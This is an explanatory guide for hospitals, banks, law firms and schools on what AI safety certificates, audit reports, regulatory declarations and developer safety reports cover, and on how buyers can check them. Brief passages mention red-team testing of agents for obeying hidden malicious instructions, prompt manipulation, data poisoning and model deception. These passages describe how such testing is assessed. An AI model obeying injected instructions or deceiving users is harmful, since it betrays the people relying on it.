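# AI Safety Certificates: What They Tell Hospitals, Banks, Law Firms and Schools, and How to Check Them

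## What an AI safety certificate is and who relies on it

An AI safety certificate is a written statement by an outside body that an AI product, or the organisation behind it, met a stated set of requirements. Buyers use the phrase more loosely for a range of documents, including certificates of compliance with international standards, accountants' reports, official permissions and the safety reports that AI companies write about themselves. Hospitals, banks, law firms and schools rely on these documents because they mostly cannot inspect the AI products they buy. Most of the documents cover something narrower than safety as a patient or pupil would understand it, such as how a company protects data or organises its oversight of AI.

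Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant that transcribes consultations and drafts clinical notes, which the doctor should check and sign. The company that sells the assistant (the vendor) rents access to a general-purpose language model from the company that trained it (the model developer), then adds its own instructions, templates and a connection to the hospital's records. The hospital is the deployer because it puts the product to use. The vendor's sales folder contains a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on the vendor's controls over customer data. For the model itself, the vendor points to a safety report on the developer's website.

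This is an ordinary purchase. In a survey of health-system leaders published by UPMC Enterprises (2026), part of a large Pittsburgh hospital group, clinical documentation was the most commonly named use of AI, at 52%. Heidi Health, which sells an assistant of this kind, advertises both an ISO 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report. But the hospital could not learn from any of the three documents in the folder how often the assistant writes down the wrong drug.

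### The chain from model developer to patient

The hospital in the example has a contract with one company, but the AI supply chain includes many organisations. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, call one organisation upstream of another when it provides inputs that the other's AI work depends on, and they call the receiver downstream. They searched public documents, starting from 36 large model providers, and found about 9,700 organisations linked by supply, investment, partnership and similar ties. The count doesn't include private deals.

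The model developer has the most detailed evidence about the model: training records, internal test results, known failures and incident reports. It publishes only some of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that the public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, and that outsiders can seldom tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results. The vendor has much the same safety report as everyone else, perhaps with a few extra documents provided under contract.

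The vendor knows things that nobody upstream does, including its own instructions to the model, the error rates from its trial notes (if it measured any) and other customers' complaints. The hospital receives the certificate and the SOC 2 report, but the working papers behind them stay with the vendor and its auditors. Once the assistant is running, the hospital gathers its own evidence, chiefly the corrections that doctors make before they sign. The patient sees a consent notice at most. If a wrong drug is entered in the record and the next doctor acts on it, the patient suffers the injury, the hospital faces the complaint, the vendor may lose a customer, and the model developer may never hear of it. Loan applicants, law firms' clients and pupils are in the same position as the patient.

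*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the institution answerable for a risk may not know about it. Companies further up the supply chain may keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. They may not realise that they created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when their products are combined. In the third case, for example, a model that tends to complete patterns, used with a template that requires examination findings, could record normal findings for a patient whom nobody examined. Neither company would have found that fault by testing its own product.

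For this reason, Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model the company builds on. Both certificates in the hospital's folder are about the vendor, so the hospital has only the developer's own claims about the model to rely on.

### Certification, accreditation, attestation, approval and self-declaration

Sales material treats these words as near-synonyms, and official documents sometimes do too. They are all based on conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines as the demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled. The object of the assessment can be a product, process, organisation, person or claim. The standard classifies assessments by who performs them. A first party is the maker, or a consultant working under the maker's control. A second party, such as a purchaser,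 has a user's interest in the object. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object. Kim (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, prefers third parties because they avoid conflicts of interest.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. The vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for example, covers the vendor's management system. ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone, so the certificate must come from a separate certification body.

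Accreditation applies to the certifiers themselves. An accreditation body formally recognises that a certification body works to international standards, as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service does for certifiers there. Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO warns that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. The term can be confusing in health care, because hospitals also receive "accreditation" from bodies such as the Joint Commission in the United States.

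In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, attestation means issuing any statement, after a decision, that someone has demonstrated that requirements are met. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary page from a European data-infrastructure association, repeats this definition and notes that the assurance does not by itself provide a contractual or other legal guarantee, which buyers tend to miss. Businesses usually use the word more narrowly to mean an accountant's report, such as a vendor's SOC 2 report.

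Approval is a public authority's permission for a company to market or use a product. One example is the US Food and Drug Administration's clearance of software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans.

A self-declaration is a first party's statement about itself. England's health service keeps a national list of AI note-writing assistants that relies largely on such statements. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) urged hospitals and clinics to use the list of 19 suppliers and described the technology as accurate and protective of data. The list's own page, NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*, says that the local organisation is responsible for all assurance and decision-making. A hospital manager who read only the announcement might think NHS England had checked the products itself.

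The tender notice for the same list, NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, required suppliers to hold "class 1 Medical Device Accreditation". Class I is the lowest-risk category of medical device, and British manufacturers of most Class I products declare conformity themselves and register with the regulator. Accreditation means an independent check on certifiers, but the notice used the word for what is mostly a self-declaration. A buyer does better to ask who made the statement, what it covers and which requirements it was made against than to rely on the term used.

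### From the certificate to safe use

A sound certificate supports the claim that the object assessed met stated criteria, on the evidence examined, at the time of the assessment. The deployer needs to know whether the product is safe enough for its own use now. Two ISO/IEC terms nearly match these claims. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, while validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Certificates mostly offer verification, but buyers tend to read them as validation.

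To get from one claim to the other, the hospital has to accept five further statements.

1. The certificate covers the right object. A certificate for a management system is some distance from the notes that the assistant writes. The experts behind the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* (2024) wanted joint certificates that would combine management-system and product certification.
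2. The issuer was competent, and free enough of the vendor to report bad news. Buyers find this hard to judge. Shea Brown, who runs the AI audit firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate".
3. The evaluation was sound. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, complain that current methods score models in controlled settings and leave out the people, safeguards and working routines around them.
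4. The product in use is the same as the one that the issuer examined. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an accurate audit finding misleading within days or weeks.
5. The setting is similar. Good results on clear recordings of short consultations may not carry over to a noisy emergency department. Government testing does not fill this gap either: the UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models, but, as Raconteur notes, it does not assess what a model will do in a particular organisation.

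It is sensible to check these five statements in order, because the later checks take more work, from reading a page to running a trial on the wards, and studying the test methods is pointless if the certificate is for another product. A buyer who is 90% sure of each statement, given the ones before it, should be only about 59% sure of all five (0.9⁵). If any of them is false, the certificate is no longer a reason to think the assistant safe, although the assistant is not necessarily dangerous.

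Ontario has made almost exactly this purchase, and its auditors later found faults in it. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, drew up a list of approved "AI scribes", as doctors call note-writing assistants, and clinics could buy from the list starting in April 2025. In ISO/IEC terms the agency was a second party, since the standard's examples include central government purchasers. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings and had medical professionals review the resulting notes. All 20 approved products made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. Nine invented material, such as a statement that there were "no masses found", which was not in the recording. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental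 health in at least one of the two tests.

Two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate for real clinics. If anything, the test made the products look better than they are, because vendors produced their notes offline and could have run the recordings more than once. The evaluators found the problem, but it had little effect on the scores because accuracy of the notes counted for 4% of the points, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. Neither had a minimum score, and a vendor could score zero on all three of accuracy, security and bias controls and still pass.

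Supply Ontario writes in *Tender-20123*, the public page for the list, that vendors had to provide at least one recognised security certification, and it names SOC 2, ISO 27001 and HITRUST. The auditors found that 11 of the 20 vendors had submitted none of these. The tender rules had let bidders offer a timeline for supplying documents later. When a vendor did submit a SOC 2 report, reviewers checked that it came on time and whether it noted exceptions. They did not check whether the controls in it addressed the risks of AI, which is the first of the five statements.

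Doctors at the end of this process saw a list of approved products. Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use AI scribes, recall in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons to learn* (2026) the assurance that approved products met "provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy, and secure data storage". The products may have met the requirements as written, but the assurance was a poor guide to whether a scribe's note would name the right drug.

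### Why institutions rely on certificates at all

Few hospitals could test every AI tool well enough themselves to disregard certificates, even after a case like Ontario's. In the UPMC survey, 92% of organisations reported testing outside AI tools before use, but their methods ranged from formal test protocols to small pilots. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, a news report on the same results, adds that only 11 of the 25 executives had a data platform or similar environment to test in, and that some found testing difficult when the AI was built into a vendor's platform. This evidence is thin because it comes from only 25 executives describing their own organisations, probably favourably.

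Whether a hospital evaluates AI locally depends largely on money and skill. *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, published by the Association of Health Care Journalists, describes a study of predictive models led by Paige Nong. Local evaluation was more common in hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to larger systems or had built their own models. The team listed cost, a lack of technical capacity and the belief that nobody required it among the likely reasons hospitals skip it. A small rural hospital relies on the vendor's certificate because it has little other evidence to go on.

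Trade secrecy limits what even a rich, expert buyer can learn. Developers have some good reasons to withhold detail, since a full account of a model's safeguards would help people trying to break them. They also have commercial reasons. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who favor more certification, observe that a firm which documents its product's limitations reveals weaknesses to competitors and to lawyers who might sue it, while a rival that stays silent avoids that risk. They connect this to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones distrust every seller's claims equally, and careful work stops being profitable. An auditor can help by reading confidential material under a non-disclosure agreement and publishing only a conclusion. Large companies liked this arrangement enough to make SOC 2 reports nearly compulsory for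 their suppliers, though no law requires them.

Separate testing is also wasteful. If a hundred hospitals each test the same five assistants, they run 500 evaluations when five might have been enough. ISO likewise argues that shared standards reduce duplicate testing in international trade. Brundage and colleagues expect shared independent audits to help most where in-house expertise is weakest.

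Everyone who relies on a shared evaluation inherits its mistakes, as Ontario's clinics did. Sharing also works only for what customers have in common. A vendor's controls over stored data are largely the same for every customer, so one competent audit of them can serve all. But the quality of the notes can differ from one customer to the next. Fathom stresses that the same model can be used for customer service, clinical recommendations or loan underwriting, and that each use has its own ways of failing. No certification body has evidence about how the assistant handles one hospital's accents, drug names and templates until somebody tries it there.

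## Reading what a certificate covers

A buyer can often check the first of the five statements, that the certificate covers the right object, from the document itself. For each document in the sales folder, the buyer writes down seven things:

1. Object: the organisation, department, product or model that the issuer assessed, with its version.
2. Criteria: the requirements that the issuer applied, with their edition, and who wrote them.
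3. Evidence examined: policies, interviews, samples of records, or tests of the product itself.
4. Issuer: the body that signed the document.
5. Date and expiry: when the assessment took place, what period it covers and when it lapses.
6. Exclusions: the offices, features, suppliers and requirements that the issuer left out.
7. What the deployer may see: a one-page certificate, a full report or the test results.

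Recording empty fields is also useful, because you can then ask the vendor about them. The criteria and evidence need the closest reading. Requiring a procedure for testing notes is much weaker than requiring that the notes contain few errors, and an auditor who only read the procedure knows less than one who ran the test.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls its work with AI. Clauses 4 to 10 require the organisation to define the system's scope (clause 4), secure its leaders' commitment (5), assess risks and effects on people (6), provide staff and resources (7), run the processes it planned (8), measure how well they work (9) and correct what goes wrong (10). Annex A lists controls, which are specific measures such as recording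 where data came from. Joe Sigman, a manager at Schellman, an American firm that sells these audits, counts 38 controls under nine objectives in *ISO 42001* (2025).

An organisation chooses the controls that its risks call for and records the choice in a statement of applicability, with a reason for each control it includes or leaves out. Two vendors with identical certificates can therefore have different controls in force. Sigman writes as though a certified company must comply with all 38 controls, but a webinar by BSI (2026), the British national standards body, which also sells certification, more accurately describes them as selectable. A hospital buying the note-writing assistant should ask for the vendor's statement and look first for the controls on testing, on monitoring the product in use and on suppliers, since the vendor rents its model from another company.

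Even a vendor that adopts every control in ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't have to reach any particular level of accuracy. The control on verification and validation requires the vendor to define how it will test an AI system, but lets it choose the criteria. One vendor might tolerate three wrong drugs per hundred notes, and another only one per thousand. Both could pass if they wrote down their limits, tested against them and acted on the results. An auditor might well object that the first limit is a poor response to the risk, but the standard sets no maximum error rate. BSI makes a similar distinction, noting that the EU AI Act calls for design, verification and validation of each AI system, while ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the process.

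The scope can also be small. According to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the "organisation" in the standard can be a single department of a larger company. A software group could certify its research division and then sell an assistant that another division built. The same FAQ says a new company can be certified before it is fully operational if it has procedures in place and can show evidence of them, so a company may hold a certificate before its product has any customers.

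The audit has two stages. According to Sigman, the first takes a day or two and mainly covers design and documents. The second usually lasts one to three weeks, when auditors interview staff, observe processes and collect evidence. The certificate is valid for three years, and shorter surveillance audits in the second and third years recheck clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of the controls. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, first bases audit time on the number of employees involved in the AI life cycle, then adjusts it for factors such as complexity, sensitive uses and outside suppliers. The starting estimate for a ten-person vendor is therefore short even if its assistant writes notes for thousands of patients, although the sensitive use should lengthen the audit.

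### SOC 2

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), a professional body for accountants, sets the criteria for a SOC 2 report. Its magazine, Journal of Accountancy (2026), describes SOC reports as assurance for a service provider's customers that the provider's controls over their data are suitably designed and work effectively.

In a Type I report, the accountant gives an opinion on the design of the controls at one date. In a Type II report, the accountant also gives an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months, and lists the tests and their results. Suppose the vendor promises to close the accounts of departing staff within a day. For Type I, the accountant checks that a suitable procedure exists. For Type II, the accountant also takes a sample of people who left during the period and compares their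 departure dates with the dates their accounts were closed. A buyer should prefer Type II and read the exceptions, the cases where a control failed the test.

The five categories of the Trust Services Criteria are security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Baker Tilly, an accounting firm, explains that a report can cover any combination that includes security. Processing integrity is the category closest to the accuracy of a clinical note. It concerns whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. A vendor can leave it out. Even if the vendor includes it, the accountant tests controls and doesn't normally compare a sample of notes with the recordings.

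None of the current criteria is specific to AI, though Sigman points out that a vendor can add AI controls to its own report. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the AICPA published a draft update in October with new "points of focus", the considerations under each criterion. They cover AI governance, model monitoring, training data and automated decisions. They also cover two kinds of attack, prompt manipulation (feeding a model text that makes it misbehave) and data poisoning (tampering with what a model learns from). Comments close on 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, with early adoption allowed, so most reports that a hospital receives before 2028 will probably follow the old ones. A second proposal would change the rules for how a company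 describes its system in the report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

A report under the new criteria might still contain little about AI. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that, under the existing guidance, a company's controls need not address every point of focus under a criterion. The company and its auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion. If the AICPA keeps that rule, a vendor could pass in 2028 without a control for monitoring its model, and the buyer would have to check the list of controls for one.

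SOC 2 reports commonly have two exclusions that are easy to miss. The vendor can "carve out" a supplier, which means the report names the supplier's service but the accountant doesn't test the supplier's controls. For the note-writing assistant, the carved-out suppliers are likely to include the cloud host and the model developer. The report may also list controls that the customer is expected to operate, such as removing a doctor's access when the doctor leaves. If the hospital doesn't operate these controls, the accountant's opinion doesn't hold for the hospital's use of the service.

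Vendors normally release the full report only under a confidentiality agreement, but a serious customer can usually get it. The report has no expiry date, but it covers only a past date or period. For the months since then, the vendor may offer a "bridge letter", its own statement that nothing important has changed.

### Schemes that test a product or an agent

AIUC-1 deals more directly with how the product behaves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) created it for AI agents, which plan a task and carry it out with software tools. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a site about software quality, cautions that AIUC-1 is the commercial initiative of one small company. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) lists six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Sigman again has an interest, because Schellman became the scheme's first authorised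 auditor in February 2026 (Schellman, 2026).

According to Sigman, the assessment typically takes four to eight weeks. After the vendor and the assessors agree which agents are in scope, AIUC looks for gaps in the vendor's policies, documentation and safeguards, and helps the vendor close them. AIUC then attacks the system to see whether it invents content, leaks data, uses its tools unsafely, produces harmful output or obeys malicious instructions hidden in its input. An auditor then reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. BSI offers one part of this, an audit of the vendor's governance, policies and operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reports that the testing uses thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents and is repeated at least once a quarter.

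AIUC-1's adversarial testing is better evidence about an assistant than anything in an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but it measures how the product holds up when somebody is trying to make it fail. A hospital also needs to know how often the assistant fails in ordinary use, for instance when a tired doctor mumbles one of two similar drug names. A high pass rate on adversarial tests can't be converted into an error rate for ordinary use. The buyer should also read the certificate's object field carefully, because a vendor may sell one version of an assistant that drafts notes and another that also places orders. The buyer should find out which agent, tools and model version AIUC tested, and ask for the results of the latest retest. *AIUC-1*, a Zeno.FM podcast with AIUC's co-founder, mentions a 100-page audit report. It also mentions quarterly updates to the framework, so the buyer should note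 which edition the auditor used.

AIUC-1 and SOC 2 will soon be offered together. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported in October that AICPA and AIUC had developed a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Business risk is not the same as risk to patients, although giving a patient the wrong drug would presumably count as both. The joint certification is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Vendors can already obtain AIUC-1 and SOC 2 separately. For example, Fieldguide, whose AI agents work on audit and advisory engagements, holds AIUC-1 certification, a SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

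Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, reported in October that BSI's own new schemes cover high-risk biometric systems, the performance of large language models and the management of product risk. The performance scheme would be the relevant one for the note-writing assistant, and a certificate for product risk management would not be a substitute. "Assured by BSI" on a vendor's website could refer to either certificate.

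The biometric scheme also shows why the object field should state the use. BSI says its accreditation covers emotion recognition systems, which infer how people feel from their faces, voices or movements. The EU AI Act bans most emotion recognition in schools and workplaces. A school that relied on a sound certificate to buy such a system could still break the law by using it in a classroom.

Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, reports that Germany's TÜV inspection bodies will start a joint certification programme in 2027 with three different kinds of check. They have finished pilots with a software company, the Baden-Württemberg police and CoPilot Pflege, and plan to use what they learned to finalise the criteria. International guidance on how to design such schemes was still a draft in autumn 2026, according to DIN's listing for *ISO/IEC DIS 42007*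 (2026). For now, each scheme's owner decides what counts as a pass, so a buyer can't assume that two product certificates are comparable.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI in products that already need an outside check under other EU law, as many medical devices do. The second is AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as grading exams, scoring people's creditworthiness and triaging emergency patients. A law firm's AI research assistant will usually be in neither group, in which case its vendor has no assessment under the Act to show.

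For most uses in Annex III, the vendor assesses itself. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. The result is a self-declaration backed by legal penalties. An outside assessor, which EU law calls a notified body, is required mainly for products that already need one under product-specific law, and for biometric systems whose makers have not fully applied the EU's harmonised standards. BSI's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* describes the outside assessment of biometric systems as an evaluation of technical documentation, quality management and supporting evidence. In an undated FAQ, the AIQI Consortium said it knew of no notified bodies under the Act. That may be out of date, and buyers can look up current notified bodies in the European Commission's public database.

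The CE marking alone does not show which laws it refers to, because many EU laws use the same mark. On a clinical product, it may refer only to medical device law. The buyer should ask for the declaration of conformity, which lists the laws the maker claims to meet. If a notified body took part in the assessment at the production stage or as the Act requires, its four-digit number follows the letters "CE".

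Most vendors don't need any of this yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A vendor that advertises "AI Act certification" in December 2026 has either been certified early or is describing something else, perhaps its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which Sigman says doesn't guarantee compliance with the Act.

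Another possibility is EN 18286, a European standard for quality management under the Act. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (July 2026) says the standard provides a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume that a company following it meets the matching legal requirements. Under the Act, a standard has that effect only once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal, and a BSI webinar two days before that announcement listed EN 18286 as not yet cited. A buyer who sees this claim should check the Journal for the citation.

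The Act also places duties on deployers, and no vendor's certificate fulfills them. Under Article 26, an institution that uses a high-risk system must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep the logs under the institution's control for at least six months. If the institution has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the vendor and the authorities. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use. This requirement applies to public bodies and private providers of public services for most Annex III uses, and to any deployer that scores creditworthiness or prices life and health insurance. A state school that grades exams with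 AI and a bank that scores loan applicants would both have to do this assessment.

The Act gives deployers more information than its weak form of assessment suggests. The technical file goes to the authorities and any notified body, but Article 13 entitles the deployer to instructions for use that include the system's level of accuracy and the circumstances that could affect it. An exam grader whose provider declared its own compliance will therefore have to come with an accuracy figure, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an independent auditor does not include.

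### US government tests before release

A vendor may also say that the US government tested the underlying model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework within 60 days under which AI companies could submit their most capable models to the government up to 30 days before release. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that taking part was voluntary. A hospital can therefore identify the issuer and, roughly, the object, but not the criteria, the tests or what counts as a pass. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the order to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, so the tests very probably cover computer security, but there is no sign that they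 cover the accuracy of clinical notes.

The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, argues that the companies still need permission. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It released the model broadly only after the administration gave what Axios called a "green light".

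The group makes a good case about the government's power over AI companies, but that case gives a hospital nothing to rely on. A licence is useful to a third party when its conditions are public and the holder can show it. Here the conditions are secret, and a release after government review may mean only that nobody objected. The White House accord of September 2026 might produce something a buyer can use, but that depends partly on who carries out its independent assessments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" there.

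### Model developers' safety reports

Large developers publish a report with most major models, under names such as "system card" or "model card". The report covers a named model as it was at release. The developer writes the criteria, usually in a safety framework that sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. It also runs most of the tests itself, sometimes with help from outside testers. The tests typically check whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into computers, whether it refuses harmful requests and whether it deceives its users.

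These reports are first-party statements, so they deserve caution, and Brundage and colleagues' complaint about missing test conditions applies to them. But they are free, often long, and contain results, including some that embarrass the developer. A buyer may learn more from one than from a page with a certification body's logo. However, the results may not be relevant to the buyer's use. A report might give the rate at which the model invents answers to general-knowledge questions, but a model could be bad at that and good at summarising a consultation. The report also leaves out everything that the vendor added to the model.

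### The documents side by side

The entries below are what a buyer will typically find. Individual documents differ, and the scope statement on the document in hand takes precedence.

| Document | Object | Criteria | Evidence examined | Issuer | Date and expiry | Usual exclusions | What the deployer may see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Management system of a company or department | Clauses 4–10 and the Annex A controls the company selects | Documents, interviews, observed processes | Certification body | Three years, with yearly surveillance | Other departments; any accuracy threshold | Certificate; statement of applicability on request |
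| SOC 2 report | Controls over a service and its data | Trust Services Criteria; only security is compulsory | Design of controls; for Type II, also samples of their operation | Accounting firm | One date (Type I) or a past period (Type II); no expiry | Carved-out suppliers; optional categories | Full report under a confidentiality agreement |
| AIUC-1 certificate | A specific AI agent | AIUC's six domains | Adversarial tests, policies, operational controls | AIUC with an authorised auditor | Retests at least quarterly | Other agents, tools and versions; ordinary error rates | Certificate; audit report and latest retest on request |
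| BSI schemes of October 2026 | Biometric system, language model performance or product risk management | Depends on the scheme | Depends on the scheme | BSI | See the certificate | The objects of the other two schemes | Certificate; ask for test results |
| EU AI Act declaration | A high-risk AI system | The Act's requirements | Technical documentation and quality management | Vendor, sometimes with a notified body | Compulsory from December 2027 or August 2028 | Systems outside the high-risk groups; the deployer's own duties | Declaration; instructions for use with accuracy figures |
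| US pre-release test | A new frontier model | Unpublished | Unpublished | US government | Before release | Vendors' products | Usually nothing beyond public statements |
| Developer's safety report | A named model | The developer's own | Developer's tests, some by outsiders | Model developer | At release; no expiry | The vendor's instructions, templates and connections | The published report |

### The seven fields for the note-writing assistant

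Suppose the hospital opens the vendor's folder in December 2026. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers "design and development of AI products" at the vendor's head office. The SOC 2 Type II report covers security and confidentiality for January to June 2026. The developer's safety report is about the model the vendor names in its brochure. The hospital's notes might read as follows.

1. Object: the head office's management system, the controls over the vendor's hosted service, and a general-purpose model. No document has the finished assistant as its object.
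2. Criteria: ISO/IEC 42001 with the controls the vendor selected, two of the five SOC 2 categories, and the developer's own thresholds. None of them sets a limit on wrong drugs or invented findings.
3. Evidence examined: procedures and interviews for the certificate, samples of security records for the SOC 2 report, and tests of the bare model for the safety report. Nobody compared a note with a recording.
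4. Issuer: a certification body, an accounting firm and the model developer. The hospital has not yet checked the first two.
5. Date and expiry: the certificate has two years left. The SOC 2 period ended more than five months ago, and the folder contains no bridge letter. The safety report dates from the model's release.
6. Exclusions: the team that writes the note templates works in another office, outside the certificate's scope. The SOC 2 report carves out the model developer and omits processing integrity.
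7. What the deployer may see: the certificate, the safety report and, under a confidentiality agreement, the full SOC 2 report. The vendor has not yet supplied its statement of applicability.

The hospital can now write a short, specific letter to the vendor. It should ask for the statement of applicability and a bridge letter, and whether the template team follows the certified procedures. Most importantly, it should ask for the vendor's own tests of finished notes: which version the vendor tested, how many consultations it used, who compared the notes with the recordings, and how many notes had the wrong drug. A vendor that holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and included the control on verification and validation should have records of these tests, so a refusal or a long delay would itself be informative.

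## Checking who issued the certificate and who paid

The hospital still has to check whether the certification body and the accounting firm that issued the documents were competent and independent of the vendor. Someone in the purchasing office can do much of this in an afternoon, using public databases and a few emails. Registers are useful for checking whether a certificate is real but much less useful for judging independence, because the vendor nearly always chose and paid the assessor.

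### Registers, accreditation and peer review

A vendor can alter a PDF or keep displaying a certificate after the issuer has withdrawn it, so the buyer should check the certificate with a source other than the vendor. Many certification bodies have a search page on their websites, and IAF CertSearch, an international database, covers management-system certificates from accredited bodies. The buyer should compare the company's legal name, the standard, the scope and the status in the entry with the vendor's copy. A missing entry doesn't prove forgery, since some certifiers upload late and unaccredited ones may not appear at all. If there is no entry, the buyer can write to the certifier at an address from the certifier's website. SOC 2 reports have no comparable public register, so the buyer has to ask the accounting firm whether it signed the report. The firm may want the vendor's permission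 before it answers.

The next check is whether the certifier is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. A certifier with long experience of ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, may not be. Accreditation bodies such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States publish directories of the standards each certifier is accredited to audit. For ISO/IEC 42001, the accreditation body should have assessed the certifier against ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025. That standard adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, and covers what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. The hospital's certificate has two of its three years left, so the auditors finished around December 2025. The certifier may still have been moving to the new rules then, so it is fair to ask whether it had been assessed against them.

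In the US, state boards of accountancy license accounting firms, and a buyer can look up the licence. Firms that issue SOC 2 reports are also peer reviewed every three years. Another accounting firm examines a sample of their work and rates it pass, pass with deficiencies or fail. The AICPA runs the programme and lets the public search the results. A fail is a good reason to distrust a firm's report, but a pass is weaker evidence than it sounds because the reviewer saw only a few engagements, perhaps more than two years ago. The firm also normally chooses and pays its own reviewer, subject to the programme's approval.

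### Who chose, paid and advised the assessor

Vendors pay for almost all the certificates a hospital sees, so it is impractical to reject a certificate for that reason alone. The hospital learns more by asking about the assessor. Did the vendor change assessors shortly before it passed? Did a consultant or software supplier introduce the assessor, and how much of the assessor's business comes from that source? Would the assessor have earned the same fee for an unfavourable report?

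The hospital should also ask whether the assessor advised on the controls, since an assessor that helped design a control would be judging its own work. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certification bodies from selling management-system consultancy, and requires them to wait two years before certifying a system whose internal audits they carried out. Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, describes an evaluator that helps design controls, then agrees to a narrow scope, tests those same controls and issues a favourable report. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start and to accept independent quality review. Schellman would probably benefit from such rules, but they are ordinary practice in accounting.

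Under AIUC-1, the same company helps the vendor close gaps, then tests the agent, and also authorises the outside auditor who makes the final decision. This is a conflict of interest, so a buyer should ask the auditor what it examined itself. If the company also insures the agent, it has a reason to find faults before they cost it money, which may offset some of the conflict.

### The Delve affair

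Many young software companies prepare for SOC 2 with a compliance platform, software that gathers evidence and supplies template policies. The platform's maker often introduces them to an auditor too. Delve, an American start-up, sold such a platform. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), it quickly reached a valuation of $300 million. In March 2026 an anonymous employee of one of its customers accused Delve of faking compliance on a large scale.

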